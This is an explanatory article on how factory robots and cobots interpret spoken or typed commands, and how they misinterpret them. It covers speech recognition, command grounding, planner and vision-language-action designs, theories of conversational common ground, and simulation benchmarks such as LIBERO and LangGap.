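# Factory robots that misunderstand natural-language commands, and how they and their human instructors reach shared understanding

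## How a factory robot turns a sentence into a movement

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms that weld, assemble, pack and carry parts in factories. For decades specialists have programmed them in code. Some now take spoken or typed instructions in ordinary language. Most of these are research prototypes, though robot makers have begun to sell products with the same aim. The instructor is whoever tells the robot what to do, such as an operator, a technician or a co-worker at the same bench. A robot misinterprets a command when it acts on a meaning the instructor did not intend. For example, it may put the wrong bolt in the tray, or swing towards someone who expected it to swing away.

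A conventionally programmed robot has no sentence to interpret. Its program lists positions and actions (go to this point, close the gripper, go to that point, open it), and the arm repeats the list until someone edits it. If the parts bin has moved ten centimetres, the gripper closes in the old place and misses the part. Technicians write these programs in the manufacturer's own language, such as ABB's RAPID, and *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) reports that such languages are still the norm for robot arms. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, write that complex reprogramming takes specialised expertise and that conventional robots typically work in areas separated from people. They contrast these robots with cobots, collaborative robots built to work near people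 without a full safety fence. Yearly cobot installations rose from 11,000 in 2017 to 55,000 in 2022.

### Who gives the command, and when

Plain-language commands are most useful where a robot changes jobs often, because they save calling in a programmer each time. During setup, a technician can teach the arm a routine by talking it through the steps. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (Parikka and Pieters, 2025) describes a voice-controlled arm built at Tampere University in Finland. The instructor says "record policy", gives commands one at a time, and then says "save policy" to store the routine under a name. When a line switches to a new product variant, the cost of repeated manual programming can limit how flexible the robot cell is. To address this, *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) uses a language model to write the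 vendor's code from a plain-language request, then runs the code in a simulator to expose failures that checking the text alone would miss.

In joint assembly, the instructor's hands are full. In *Human-Guided Co-Manipulation of Carbon Fiber Plies* (2026), a person and a robot hold the same sheet of material while the person steers with phrases such as "move up" and "open gripper". Operators also step in while machines are running normally. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) notes that operators increasingly supervise automated machines, and proposes that they change machine settings by speaking instead of tapping a screen.

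A misinterpreted command is more dangerous in joint assembly than at changeover. At changeover, the command goes through a simulator first, so a mistake wastes some time at a desk. In joint assembly, the robot acts on the mistake by moving a metal arm beside someone who is holding the other end of the part.

### One command, stage by stage

In an invented example, a cobot feeds an assembly bench from a cell where open bins of M6, M8 and M10 bolts (the number is the thread diameter in millimetres) sit beside a row of numbered trays. The instructor wants an M8 and says, "Put a bolt in tray 1."

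Speech recognition comes first. In the Tampere system, a key press starts the recording, and a recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper turns the sound into text. Software then looks for a few fixed keywords, such as "stop", which trigger an action without going through the language model. The recogniser can run on the robot's own computers or on a remote service. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that on-board recognition is quick, private and independent of the network, while remote services offer larger models.

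Researchers grade speech recognisers by word error rate, the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted divided by the number of words spoken. This is only a rough guide to misinterpretation because it counts every error equally. If a recogniser gets one of the six words in "Put a bolt in tray 1" wrong, the rate is about 17%, whether it wrote "the" for "a", which probably changes nothing, or "nine" for "one", which sends the bolt to the wrong tray.

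Published error rates for speech recognition vary widely. Pawlowicz, Weber and Dukino (2025), in *Effectiveness of Whisper's Fine-Tuning for Domain-Specific Use Cases in the Industry*, ran Whisper on 21 recordings from a mechanical engineering firm and found a mean error of 11%, ranging from under 1% to 50% across recordings. The recordings were dictated notes from customer visits, not robot commands. Whisper transcribed most ordinary words correctly but sometimes got product names such as "HyperCut 1530" wrong, and a bolt cell is full of names like that. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, measured errors of about 19% to 31% for four leading recognisers on noisy speech, and found that single-word recordings could produce strings of invented words. The worst of those recordings came from children with a cleft lip and palate, so the finding applies only loosely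 to adult operators, but robot commands are short too.

Recognition was much better in a small test in *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023). One non-native English speaker gave 16 fixed commands ten times each, and in quiet the system recognised every one. With background noise like that of a busy restaurant, it still recognised most commands every time, but "open tool" and "close tool" only seven times out of ten. *EBuddy* (2026) likewise cites work on cobots in which recognition stayed reliable in noise, even with technical vocabulary. The gap probably comes less from the recognisers than from what people were allowed to say, since a short list of known phrases is much easier to recognise than free speech.

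Next, the text needs a structure that software can act on. One common form names an action and fills in its roles. For example, the action is "bringing", the thing brought is "bolt", and the goal is "tray 1". Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026), in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, had a language model produce structures of this sort and a rule-based checker reject any that broke the format. Of 66 test commands, which came from a general robot-command collection and not from a factory, 50 yielded a valid structure. Of those 50, 32 matched the reference answer exactly and 18 differed from it, some only slightly. A format check can therefore reject malformed output but still pass an executable instruction to do the wrong thing.

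In the bolt cell, the problem at this stage is that the instructor's sentence doesn't specify the type of bolt. The software can pass on the word "bolt" unchanged or fill in a type. If the examples in the language model's prompt feature M6 bolts, the output may well be "M6", and every later stage will treat that choice as though the instructor had made it.

The system then has to link the command's words to particular objects, places and movements, a step called command grounding. Parikka and Pieters's generated code passes a name such as "big bolt" to an object detector, which returns a position and a flag for whether it found a match. If it found none, the robot announces that it can't find the big bolt, so the instructor at least knows what went wrong. In the bolt cell, three bins match. A routine that must return one position will pick one of them, perhaps the nearest or the one with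 the highest detection score, and neither criterion is related to which bolt the job needs. The detector can also mistake a threaded stud for a bolt, and which tray is "tray 1" depends on which end of the row the count starts from.

Once the system has located the objects, it either chooses skills, which are ready-made routines such as "pick" or "hand over" that software can call by name, or writes a short program. Some errors at this stage are easy to detect, such as a call to a routine that does not exist. When asked to "press the red button", the Tampere system wrote a call to a function that its controller lacked. A valid call to the wrong routine is harder to detect. For example, the robot picks up the bolt and holds it out to the instructor because the model chose "hand over" instead of "place". Parikka and Pieters read the code generated for 50 varied commands, all of which the system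 had the tools to complete, and counted 39 successes.

Last, motion software converts the skill into joint movements. The gripper may slip, or the bolt may bounce out of the tray. Strictly speaking, these are not misinterpretations, because the robot interpreted the command correctly but failed to carry it out. The two kinds of failure can look identical to the instructor, since either way there is no bolt in tray 1. Rewording the command after a slip doesn't address the cause.

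### Two designs, and where the robot's reading shows

Systems that keep these stages separate usually use a large language model as the planner. It turns the command into a sequence of skills or a short program, and other software handles perception and movement. This helps the instructor because the model's interpretation of the command is available as text before the robot moves. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (2026), Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues at Toshiba's Cambridge laboratory used a simulated household robot. They showed the user each plan as a list of calls (pick up the egg, go to the counter, place the egg there), followed by "Is this right?" Users corrected about 20% of the plans. These users were the researchers, who were trained on the system, and a later check showed that they had still approved some wrong plans.

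Generated code is harder to inspect than a list of calls. When a speaker hesitated over "Two... twenty centimeters to the left", Whisper transcribed the number as "twotwenty", and the Tampere system's language model named its function after the garbled phrase. A line further down set the distance by subtracting 0.2 metres from one coordinate, which happened to be correct. An instructor who read only the function's name would have seen their own words repeated, stutter included, but not how far the arm was about to move.

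The other design replaces most of the separate components with a single neural network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), that takes camera images and a command and outputs movements. It contains no list of calls and no line of code in which "M6" appears, so the instructor finds out which bolt the robot has chosen by watching where the gripper goes.

Some newer VLAs write a short text plan before they act, but the arm does not always follow it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give an example in which the plan is to pick up the soup and the gripper takes the cream cheese. They found that on familiar tasks the written plans were right every time, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. Their method samples several candidate movements, simulates each one, and uses a second model to pick the one whose outcome fits the plan. It raised success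 by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that recombined known skills. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines a related worry in automated driving, that written reasoning may improve performance without reflecting how the network reached its decision. A text plan from a VLA is therefore weaker evidence of what the arm will do than a planner's list of calls, which other software executes line by line.

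Parikka and Pieters prefer the planner for industry partly because the behaviour of an all-in-one model is hard to predict precisely or to modify. The argument for the VLA is flexibility, since a planner can only combine the skills that someone has given it. For now, there is little factory evidence for either approach. Kube and colleagues rated 324 robot models, including VLAs, against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model did much of the scoring. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026) also describes manufacturing as comparatively underexplored in VLA research.

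Both designs build on decades of earlier work. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU followed typed English commands about coloured blocks in a simulated world, using a grammar and word meanings that Winograd had written by hand. It worked well in that world but not outside it. In 2011 Stefanie Tellex and colleagues gave a robotic forklift commands such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck". They replaced much of the hand-written material with a statistical system that learned, from commands paired with actions, how likely a given phrase was to refer to a given object, place or path. Large language models then took over the linguistic work. *ChunkVLA-AM* traces the recent development from planners such as SayCan to VLAs such as RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA, which learned to predict robot actions from images and instructions. Hand-written grammars are still used. On their 66 commands, Huo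 and colleagues got exact matches for 21% with a hand-written grammar alone, 36% with a language model they had trained on similar commands, and 48% with the two combined.

### The kinds of misinterpretation

The bolt cell is enough to illustrate the main ways in which a reading goes wrong.

| Kind | The instructor says | The robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | "Put a bolt in tray 1" | Fills tray 9 |
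| Ambiguity | "Put a bolt in tray 1" | Takes an M6; the instructor wanted an M8 |
| Vagueness | "Move the tray a little to the left" | Shifts it 5 cm, into the fixture; 1 cm would have done |
| Wrong object | "Pick up the M8 bolt" | Picks up an M8 stud lying next to it |
| Wrong frame of reference | "Slide the tray left" | Slides it to its own left, which is the right of the person facing it |
| Infeasible command | "Put an M12 bolt in tray 1" | Finds no M12 and takes an M10 |
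| Right words, wrong goal | "Wipe the flange first", in mid-assembly | Wipes the flange and stops, with the cover still off |

People often confuse ambiguity with vagueness, including in robotics papers. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) try to separate them in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*. Ambiguity arises when an expression has two or more distinct interpretations, as when someone asks for "the apple on the table" and there are several apples. Vagueness concerns concepts without sharp boundaries, such as a "thoroughly" clean table. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, for instance when the robot can't see whether the toy car is under the table. One command can combine them. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" doesn't specify which table or how close.

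Ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty need different remedies. The robot can resolve an ambiguous command by asking the instructor to choose from a short list, such as "M6, M8 or M10?" Whether it should ask depends on how likely each reading is and how much harm a wrong bolt would do. A vague command has no short list of readings, and "How little is a little?" is an irritating question that the instructor may not be able to answer until the tray moves. A sensible default followed by a correction works better. The Tampere system, for example, reads "a little" as 5 centimetres and accepts "Just a bit more" afterwards. The robot may be able to resolve uncertainty without any conversation, as in Sun and colleagues' example of the missing toy car, where it moves and looks.

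Their scheme does not always separate ambiguity from a choice the speaker leaves open. They class "Deliver this glass to another room" as ambiguous because there are many rooms, but a speaker who says "another room" may be happy with any of them. Similarly, any of the three types of bolt literally satisfies a request for "a bolt". The command becomes ambiguous, in the sense of having distinct readings that call for different actions, only because M6, M8 and M10 bolts are not interchangeable in the job at hand. A colleague who had been fitting M8s all morning would know which type was meant from common ground, the things that both people know and know that they share, whereas the robot has only the sentence, the camera image and whatever its builders put in the prompt.

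A robot can move the wrong object and still pass a careless check. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer relative of the VLA, models that generate movements together with predictions of what the cameras will see next. In one simulated run, the robot was told to put a cube behind a bowl but moved the bowl instead. This left the cube behind the bowl, so the scoring software, which checked only the final arrangement, counted a success.

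Frames of reference cause trouble because speakers seldom state them. "Right of the press" can mean the operator's right or the press's own right. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this ambiguity with a sofa that faces the viewer, and reports that vision-language models tend to default to the viewer's frame. The robot adds its own frames, such as the gripper's. In a case from *Seeing Across Views* (2025), the plan had to be in the left gripper's frame, and GPT-5 chose "forward", which would have driven the gripper into a cup, instead of "backward". The Tampere system's code turns "left" into a change along one fixed axis, so the arm moves the same way whichever side of the bench the instructor stands on. Its language model also failed twice on "back the other way", apparently because it interpreted "back" as a direction in the room rather than a return to where the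 arm had been.

Infeasible commands are dangerous mainly when the robot invents something to do anyway. The Tampere system often just repeats an unknown task back to the user, but when told to "Build a house" in one test, it wrote a program to pick and place "bricks", a "roof" and a "chimney", none of which existed. Using an M10 bolt in place of a missing M12 is the same behaviour, but much harder to spot.

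In the last kind of misunderstanding, the robot gets every word right but misses the purpose. Stoyanchev and colleagues describe a user who interrupts a coffee-making robot because the cup is dirty and tells it to wash the cup first. The robot should wash the cup and then go back to making the coffee, though the user never mentions coffee. The researchers tested a small GPT-5 model and a small open model on about 40 interruptions that followed a successful step. When the models could use a shorthand symbol for "resume the old plan", each got the whole plan exactly right about half the time. When they had to write out the remaining steps, accuracy fell to 24% and 21%.

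## What theories of conversation say shared understanding requires

A colleague who brings the right bolt without being told the size is relying on common ground. *Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), gives the standard account of how people build common ground. It starts from the observation that a speaker can utter a question without managing to ask it. In one of the recorded conversations, Alan wants to know whether Barbara and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she say no. Alan's sentence was complete before Barbara spoke, but it took two more turns before both of them could believe she had understood it.

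### Presenting and accepting an utterance

Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of understanding it, and the speaker registers that evidence. Until then, the listener may be in any of four states: she has not noticed that anyone spoke, has noticed but not caught the words, has caught the words but not the meaning, or has understood. In their example, Barbara seems to have understood the first part of Alan's sentence but only heard the end.

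Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than simply assuming it when nobody objects. This evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention, or a fitting reply. An odd reply reveals a misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx tells Chico "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's "grounding criterion" is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit, repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people planning to meet at a restaurant where one will be sitting at the bar anyway, so it matters less whether the other has the time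 right. A robot told to "slide it left" needs to check little when the bench is clear, but much more when the instructor's fingers are on the rim of the tray.

Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort holds that two people try to minimize their combined work on a contribution, from its start to its acceptance. It replaces older principles that required speakers to craft an utterance the listener could understand at once. Often it takes less effort to offer something rough and let the partner help. In an exchange Clark and Brennan quote, an expert is teaching a novice to assemble a pump. The expert tells the novice to take the spout, describes it as the little one like the end of an oil can, waits for "Okay", and only then explains where it goes. By this standard, an instructor who says "Put a bolt in tray 1" is being reasonable, because a human partner could ask "M8?" to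 settle which bolt is meant, and that takes the pair less effort than an exhaustive sentence every time.

### What a robot skips when it simply starts to move

Suppose the robot receives that command, stays silent for two seconds and sets off. While the instructor was speaking, nothing showed that the microphone was live. The robot did not repeat "tray 1", so the instructor can't tell whether the number came through. It did not point at a bin or say "the M8s?", as a person usually would to confirm an object. The instructor also had no turn in which to say "yes" or "no, the bigger ones" before the arm moved.

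The robot's movement is its next turn in the conversation, and it gives some evidence of how the robot interpreted the command. An instructor who is watching can see which bin the gripper is moving toward. When people talk, a wrong next turn takes only a sentence to correct. But when the next turn is the action itself, the instructor learns of the misinterpretation while the robot is already acting on it.

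When a robot stays still, the instructor also can't tell why. The robot may not have registered the command, the recogniser may have garbled it, or the gripper may be faulty even though the software understood the command. The instructor should speak up in the first case, reword the command in the second and call a technician in the third. Some systems give more feedback. The Tampere arm announces when it cannot find an object, and the Toshiba system shows its plan and waits for approval.

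The medium determines how much effort each of these steps takes. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium can have. Face-to-face talk has six: the two people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as the other produces them, can send and receive at once, and keep their turns in order. Letters and email have the other two, since the reader can reread a message and the writer can revise it before sending. A cobot bench resembles a face-to-face setting, but a voice system that records first and processes afterwards can't acknowledge "a bolt" before the instructor reaches "tray 1". Working in instalments, as the pump expert did, then requires a key press and a wait each time. Clark and Brennan note that when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, people try to do more within a turn. Instructors therefore have a reason to put everything into one long command,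 which gives the software more to get wrong. Delays also cause problems because people read meaning into pauses. If a planner takes several seconds, the instructor may repeat the whole command.

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) describes Julie Burke's comparison of instructors who guided an apprentice through assembling a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audio tape or in writing. Whether instructor and apprentice could respond to each other made more difference than whether they spoke or wrote. Instructors who would get no response over-explained, apparently to prevent every possible problem, while those working face to face gave minimal descriptions and watched what the apprentice did. If that carries over to robots, a typed interface that responds could be better for shared understanding than a voice interface that doesn't.

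### Other meanings of "grounding"

Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, but robotics uses the word for other things. Command grounding links a phrase such as "M8 bolt" to a particular bin. The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, is how words can mean anything to a machine that defines symbols only by other symbols. Harnad compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every unknown sign leads to more unknown signs. He proposed tying the basic symbols to the system's own ability to pick things out through its senses.

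A system can make progress on Harnad's problem without making progress on common ground, and vice versa. A robot whose detector finds bolts in a camera image has at least part of what Harnad asked for, but it can still misunderstand an instructor who means the M8 bolts if its software links "bolt" to the M6 bin. A telephone booking system has no senses, but it can complete an acceptance phase by repeating a date back and waiting for the caller to say "yes".

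### Inferring the bolt from the choice of word

Listeners do not have to ask about everything, because they can infer a lot from a speaker's choice of one word over another. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) expresses this inference as a calculation, now called the rational speech act model. For example, an instructor might have to identify one of three bolts, a long steel one, a short steel one and a short brass one, with a single word from "long", "short", "steel" and "brass". If the instructor says "steel", a literal listener, who checks only which bolts the word fits, gives each steel bolt a probability of 0.5.

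A pragmatic listener also considers what else the instructor could have said. Frank and Goodman assume that speakers favour words that narrow the field. Among the words that are true of the intended object, each gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of objects it fits. "Long" and "brass" fit one bolt each and weigh 1, while "short" and "steel" fit two and weigh ½. An instructor who wants the long steel bolt can truthfully say "long" (1) or "steel" (½), so the chance of "steel" is ½ out of 1½, or one third. For the short steel bolt the true words are "short" (½) and "steel" (½), so the chance of "steel" is one half. The whole set of chances looks like this:

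| Bolt the instructor wants | "long" | "short" | "steel" | "brass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long steel | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Short steel | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Short brass | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer which bolt the speaker meant, multiplying each chance in the "steel" column by how likely that bolt was beforehand and dividing by the total of these products. If all three bolts were equally likely, the short steel bolt gets ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 0.6 and the long one gets 0.4. The short bolt is more likely because a speaker who wanted the long one had a better word available.

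Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, who saw three coloured shapes and placed bets in a game with one-word messages. One group spread their bets over the words a speaker might choose, and another over the objects a given word might mean. A third group bet on the object after learning only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and the researchers used these bets to estimate how likely each object was beforehand. In this simple game, the model's predictions fit the listeners' average bets very well, with a correlation of 0.99, or 0.87 after the researchers removed the cases where it predicted 0 or 100.

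A probability of 0.6 is weak grounds for moving an arm, and a little context can reverse the robot's choice. If the job takes the long steel bolt eight times in ten and each of the others once, the same calculation gives the long steel bolt a probability of 0.84. The model represents common ground through these prior probabilities. The result also depends on how strictly speakers choose the most informative word. Raising the weights to the fourth power, to represent a much stricter instructor, increases the original 0.6 to 0.89.

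In their supplement, Frank and Goodman assume that speaker and listener share a vocabulary and a set of objects. Either assumption can easily fail in a factory. Suppose this instructor never calls a bolt "long". Then "steel" is the only word available for the long steel bolt, so the probability that the instructor uses it for that bolt rises to 1, while the probability for the short steel bolt stays at one half. A listener who hears "steel" should now favour the long bolt two to one. Software that still assumes the instructor uses all four words gives the short steel bolt a probability of 0.6, so it picks the wrong bolt even though its arithmetic is correct.

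Different views of the bench cause a bigger problem than mismatched vocabulary. Suppose a tray hides the long steel bolt from the robot's camera but not from the instructor. The robot's software then finds only one bolt that fits "steel", the short one, and gives it a probability of 1. By the original calculation, however, an instructor who can see all three bolts and says "steel" wants the long one 40% of the time. A robot with a rule to ask whenever its confidence fell below 0.9 would have asked in the vocabulary case, but it would not ask here because its confidence is 1.

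### What the machine can detect

A hidden bolt is a small example of the problem Suchman studied. She looked at a large photocopier with a computerised "expert help system" that displayed instructions one step at a time. The machine could detect a few things, such as a closed cover or paper in a tray, and its designers had linked each of these to the next instruction. Suchman described it as having access to its users as if through a keyhole. She videotaped first-time users, often in pairs so that they would talk through what they were doing, and laid out the transcripts in columns that separated the actions the machine could detect from those it couldn't.

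In one recording, the users want several copies of a three-page document. The display shows an instruction to place all their originals in the document handler, but they put in only page one. The sensor registers a document, so the next instruction appears, which they take as confirmation that they did the right thing. When the copies are finished, they swap page one for page two for the next round. The system is still waiting for them to remove the originals from the previous round, so each side is now waiting for the other. Nothing has happened that the machine could register as an error.

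Suchman traces this to habits that people bring from conversation. New users took a new instruction to mean that their last action was correct, and no response to mean that it was incomplete. Similarly, if the robot at the bolt cell puts an M6 in tray 1 and announces "done" while the instructor is looking elsewhere, the instructor could assume that the M8 is in place.

The parallel isn't exact, since the photocopier was instructing the person and a factory robot takes instructions. Suchman also analysed a small number of encounters in great detail, which shows how such troubles arise but not how often. A robot with cameras and a language model can detect far more than a 1980s copier, but it still doesn't have the work order on the clipboard, or the warning at shift change that the last box of M8s had bad threads, unless someone enters them. Suchman's broader argument is also relevant to language-model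 planners. She held that plans are vague by nature and that people make them work by using their circumstances, so a designer who relies on the plan alone leaves out most of what makes it work.

### What joint work demands of a machine partner

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, extended Clark's ideas about conversation to joint activity in general. They argue that people who work together need to be able to predict and redirect one another and to maintain common ground. Such people also need a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to pursue the joint task, repair misunderstandings when they find them and give notice before dropping out. Under such an agreement, a robot that can't find an M12 bolt should say so rather than fit an M10 without telling anyone.

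Much of Klein, Woods and colleagues' evidence comes from aviation. Pilots on highly automated flight decks often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. An autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but the researchers observe that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late, because the right moment depends on the situation. A rule that makes a robot ask for clarification when its confidence falls below 0.9 is the same kind of threshold.

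A robot that learns an instructor's habits becomes harder to predict, which may make people less willing to adapt to it. If "a little to the left" meant 5 centimetres yesterday and means 3 today, the instructor has to relearn the phrase, even if 3 is the better guess.

In 2004 they judged that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into such an agreement. At best, they expected a partner that took language literally, as a young child or novice might. Language models have changed the typical fault from taking words too literally to filling gaps too freely. The Tampere system, for example, produced a program for building a house that relied on bricks and a chimney that did not exist.

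*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a longer companion paper, analyses how misunderstandings persist. Following Clark, it describes four successive steps in which a person attends to a message, perceives its content, understands it and acts on it. Inferring an earlier step from a later one is fairly safe, because someone who has acted suitably on a message has presumably read it, but the reverse is risky, because someone who has received a message may not have understood it. Klein and colleagues repeatedly encountered a breakdown that starts when one person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't ask about it, unaware that there is anything to know, and the first person takes the lack of questions as proof of knowledge.

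In one flight simulation, a tank was leaking fuel, but the captain wondered whether the gauge was faulty. A real leak would unbalance the plane, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but the first officer could still hold it level and assumed the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

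The bolt command fits this pattern closely. The instructor believes the robot has the job specification, which calls for M8 bolts. The software has no entry for a job specification, so nothing prompts the robot to ask about it. Because the robot doesn't ask, it seems to the instructor to know the specification.

### Dijkstra's objection, and correction as a reply

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that it is a mistake to want machines that take orders in ordinary language. He was writing about computers in general, but the argument applies with more force to machines that move. Supporters of natural-language programming reasoned that people would have less to do if the machine did more of the work of understanding. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can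 add work on both sides rather than just dividing a fixed amount differently.

Dijkstra also defended formal notation. He argued that a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to keep out of prose. He counted it as progress that programming languages produced error messages for many silly mistakes that had once led to wrong answers. Ordinary language would lose this benefit, he thought, because what people call its naturalness is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He saw the same pattern in the history of mathematics, where Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and modern mathematics depended on the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole.

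In the bolt cell, a conventional program has to give the position of a bin, so the programmer must choose between M6, M8 and M10 bolts, and usually knows which is right. An instructor who asks for "a bolt" in English can skip that choice without noticing, which leaves it to software that lacks the information to make it. A format check like Huo and colleagues' doesn't solve this problem, because a well-formed instruction can still name the wrong bolt. The instructor is also unlikely to catch the mistake, having never realised there was a choice.

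An instructor at a bench can give a rough command, watch, and say "no, the longer one". Dijkstra's argument doesn't cover this case because it treats an instruction as a finished text that the machine executes from beginning to end. People already work together this way if Clark and Brennan are right about collaborative effort, and Burke's instructors did so face to face. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that people must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it fluently. The instructor can then start with a vague command, which suits this method especially well, and add precision in small corrections while looking at the actual tray.

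The reply works only if the instructor notices the misinterpretation in time and can correct it with less effort than a precise command would have taken. A slow, one-off handover probably meets those conditions, but a routine that a technician dictates once and the robot then repeats all night does not, because nobody is watching. Dijkstra's objection stands in that case. Watching also fails when the two readings look alike, as with two bolts of the same size in different grades of steel. Corrections are in ordinary language too and can be ambiguous, as when "No, the other one" leaves two candidates in a cell with three bins.

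Dijkstra guessed that if computers had accepted only native languages from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of the art of getting from those languages to a well-defined formal system. He thought doing this well enough might have taken a few thousand years, but a rough version took less than fifty. A language-model planner does this conversion when it turns a sentence into a list of named skills, which is a formal text that a technician can read before approving it. For changeovers, using plain language to draft the program and having a person sign off on the formal text seems to keep most of what Dijkstra wanted to protect.

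### What theory alone cannot settle

In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron ran into difficulties when they tried to use Clark's account to analyse a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery performed with an endoscopic camera. Koschmann later argued in a commentary that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges from one turn to the next, and questioned its usefulness for studying awareness at the worksite. This criticism deserves weight here because surgery is closer to joint assembly than a telephone call to directory enquiries is. Surgeons talk while their hands are busy and their eyes are on a shared scene.

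Clark and Brennan predict that people will use the method that takes the least effort and gives enough understanding for the purpose. Even if they are right, they give no way to compare the two seconds a question takes with the damage of a stripped thread. Whether a robot should ask "M8?" depends on how often it would otherwise guess wrong, how long the exchange takes, and how soon instructors tire of it and start saying yes without listening. Frank and Goodman's model produces numbers, but its inputs include the vocabulary, the visible objects and the prior probability that each object is the one meant. Supplying these means finding out how instructors phrase commands on a real shop floor.

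Argument also can't establish that people treat a robot as a partner in Clark's sense. They might give it the same benefit of the doubt they would give a colleague, check everything it does, or start with one attitude and shift to the other after a week without errors. The reply to Dijkstra depends heavily on which of these they do, because an instructor who has stopped watching can't correct the robot as it goes.

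## Simulation benchmarks: do robot models follow the words?

An instructor can safely look away only if the robot's movements depend reliably on the command. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are single neural networks that turn camera images and a command into movements. Researchers test whether they follow commands reliably mostly in simulation, where they can replay the same scene and change only the wording. The most common test bed is LIBERO, a set of 130 tabletop tasks such as "put the moka pot on the stove". The model gets one typed command per attempt and succeeds if the simulator detects the required result before time runs out.

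Researchers usually report scores on four groups of ten tasks, called suites. In the Spatial suite, the scene contains two black bowls and the command specifies which one to move. The Object suite places groceries beside a basket, and each task names a different item. The Goal suite uses one scene for all ten tasks but gives each a different goal, such as opening a drawer or putting the bowl on the plate. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps.

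### Scoring well without the command

Each LIBERO task comes with one fixed sentence. Developers usually train a model on a suite's ten sentences and then test it on the same ten, character for character, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. Most object layouts also appear in only one task. A model can therefore get the same score by learning which movement goes with which picture as by learning what the sentence means.

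The same thing could happen in the bolt cell. Suppose the arm fetches an M8 in every training demonstration where the trays are in a certain pattern. The model may learn to reach for the M8 bin whenever the trays are in that pattern. Instructors who only ask for M8s would think it follows instructions well, until someone asks for an M10 and gets an M8.

Li and colleagues tested whether models follow the words by giving them the command for a different task while keeping the scene and the success criterion. Any success then meant that the model hadn't needed the command. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the open model OpenVLA, still fetched the original item 96% of the time in the Object suite when the command named another one. In the Spatial suite it picked the original bowl 74% of the time. In the Goal suite, where the picture gives no clue to the task, it never succeeded. The same model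 can appear to ignore language in one suite and depend on it completely in another, which an average over the four suites hides.

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) introduces a benchmark that removes the visual clue. It has 99 tasks: 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones that keep an original layout but change the command. If five tasks share a layout, a model that ignores the command can succeed at no more than one of them. Hou and Zhao ran π0.5, a leading VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, 20 times on each task.

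| What the new command changes | Tasks | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original LIBERO tasks) | 40 | 93.8% |
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The destination | 13 | 0% |
| Which of two similar objects to pick up | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Across all 59 new tasks, π0.5 succeeded 21.4% of the time. The model had never practised these tasks, so some of the failures could come from unfamiliar movements rather than a failure to use the command. But Hou and Zhao report that in the 260 attempts where the command gave a new destination, the arm never headed for it, which suggests that the model didn't use that part of the sentence.

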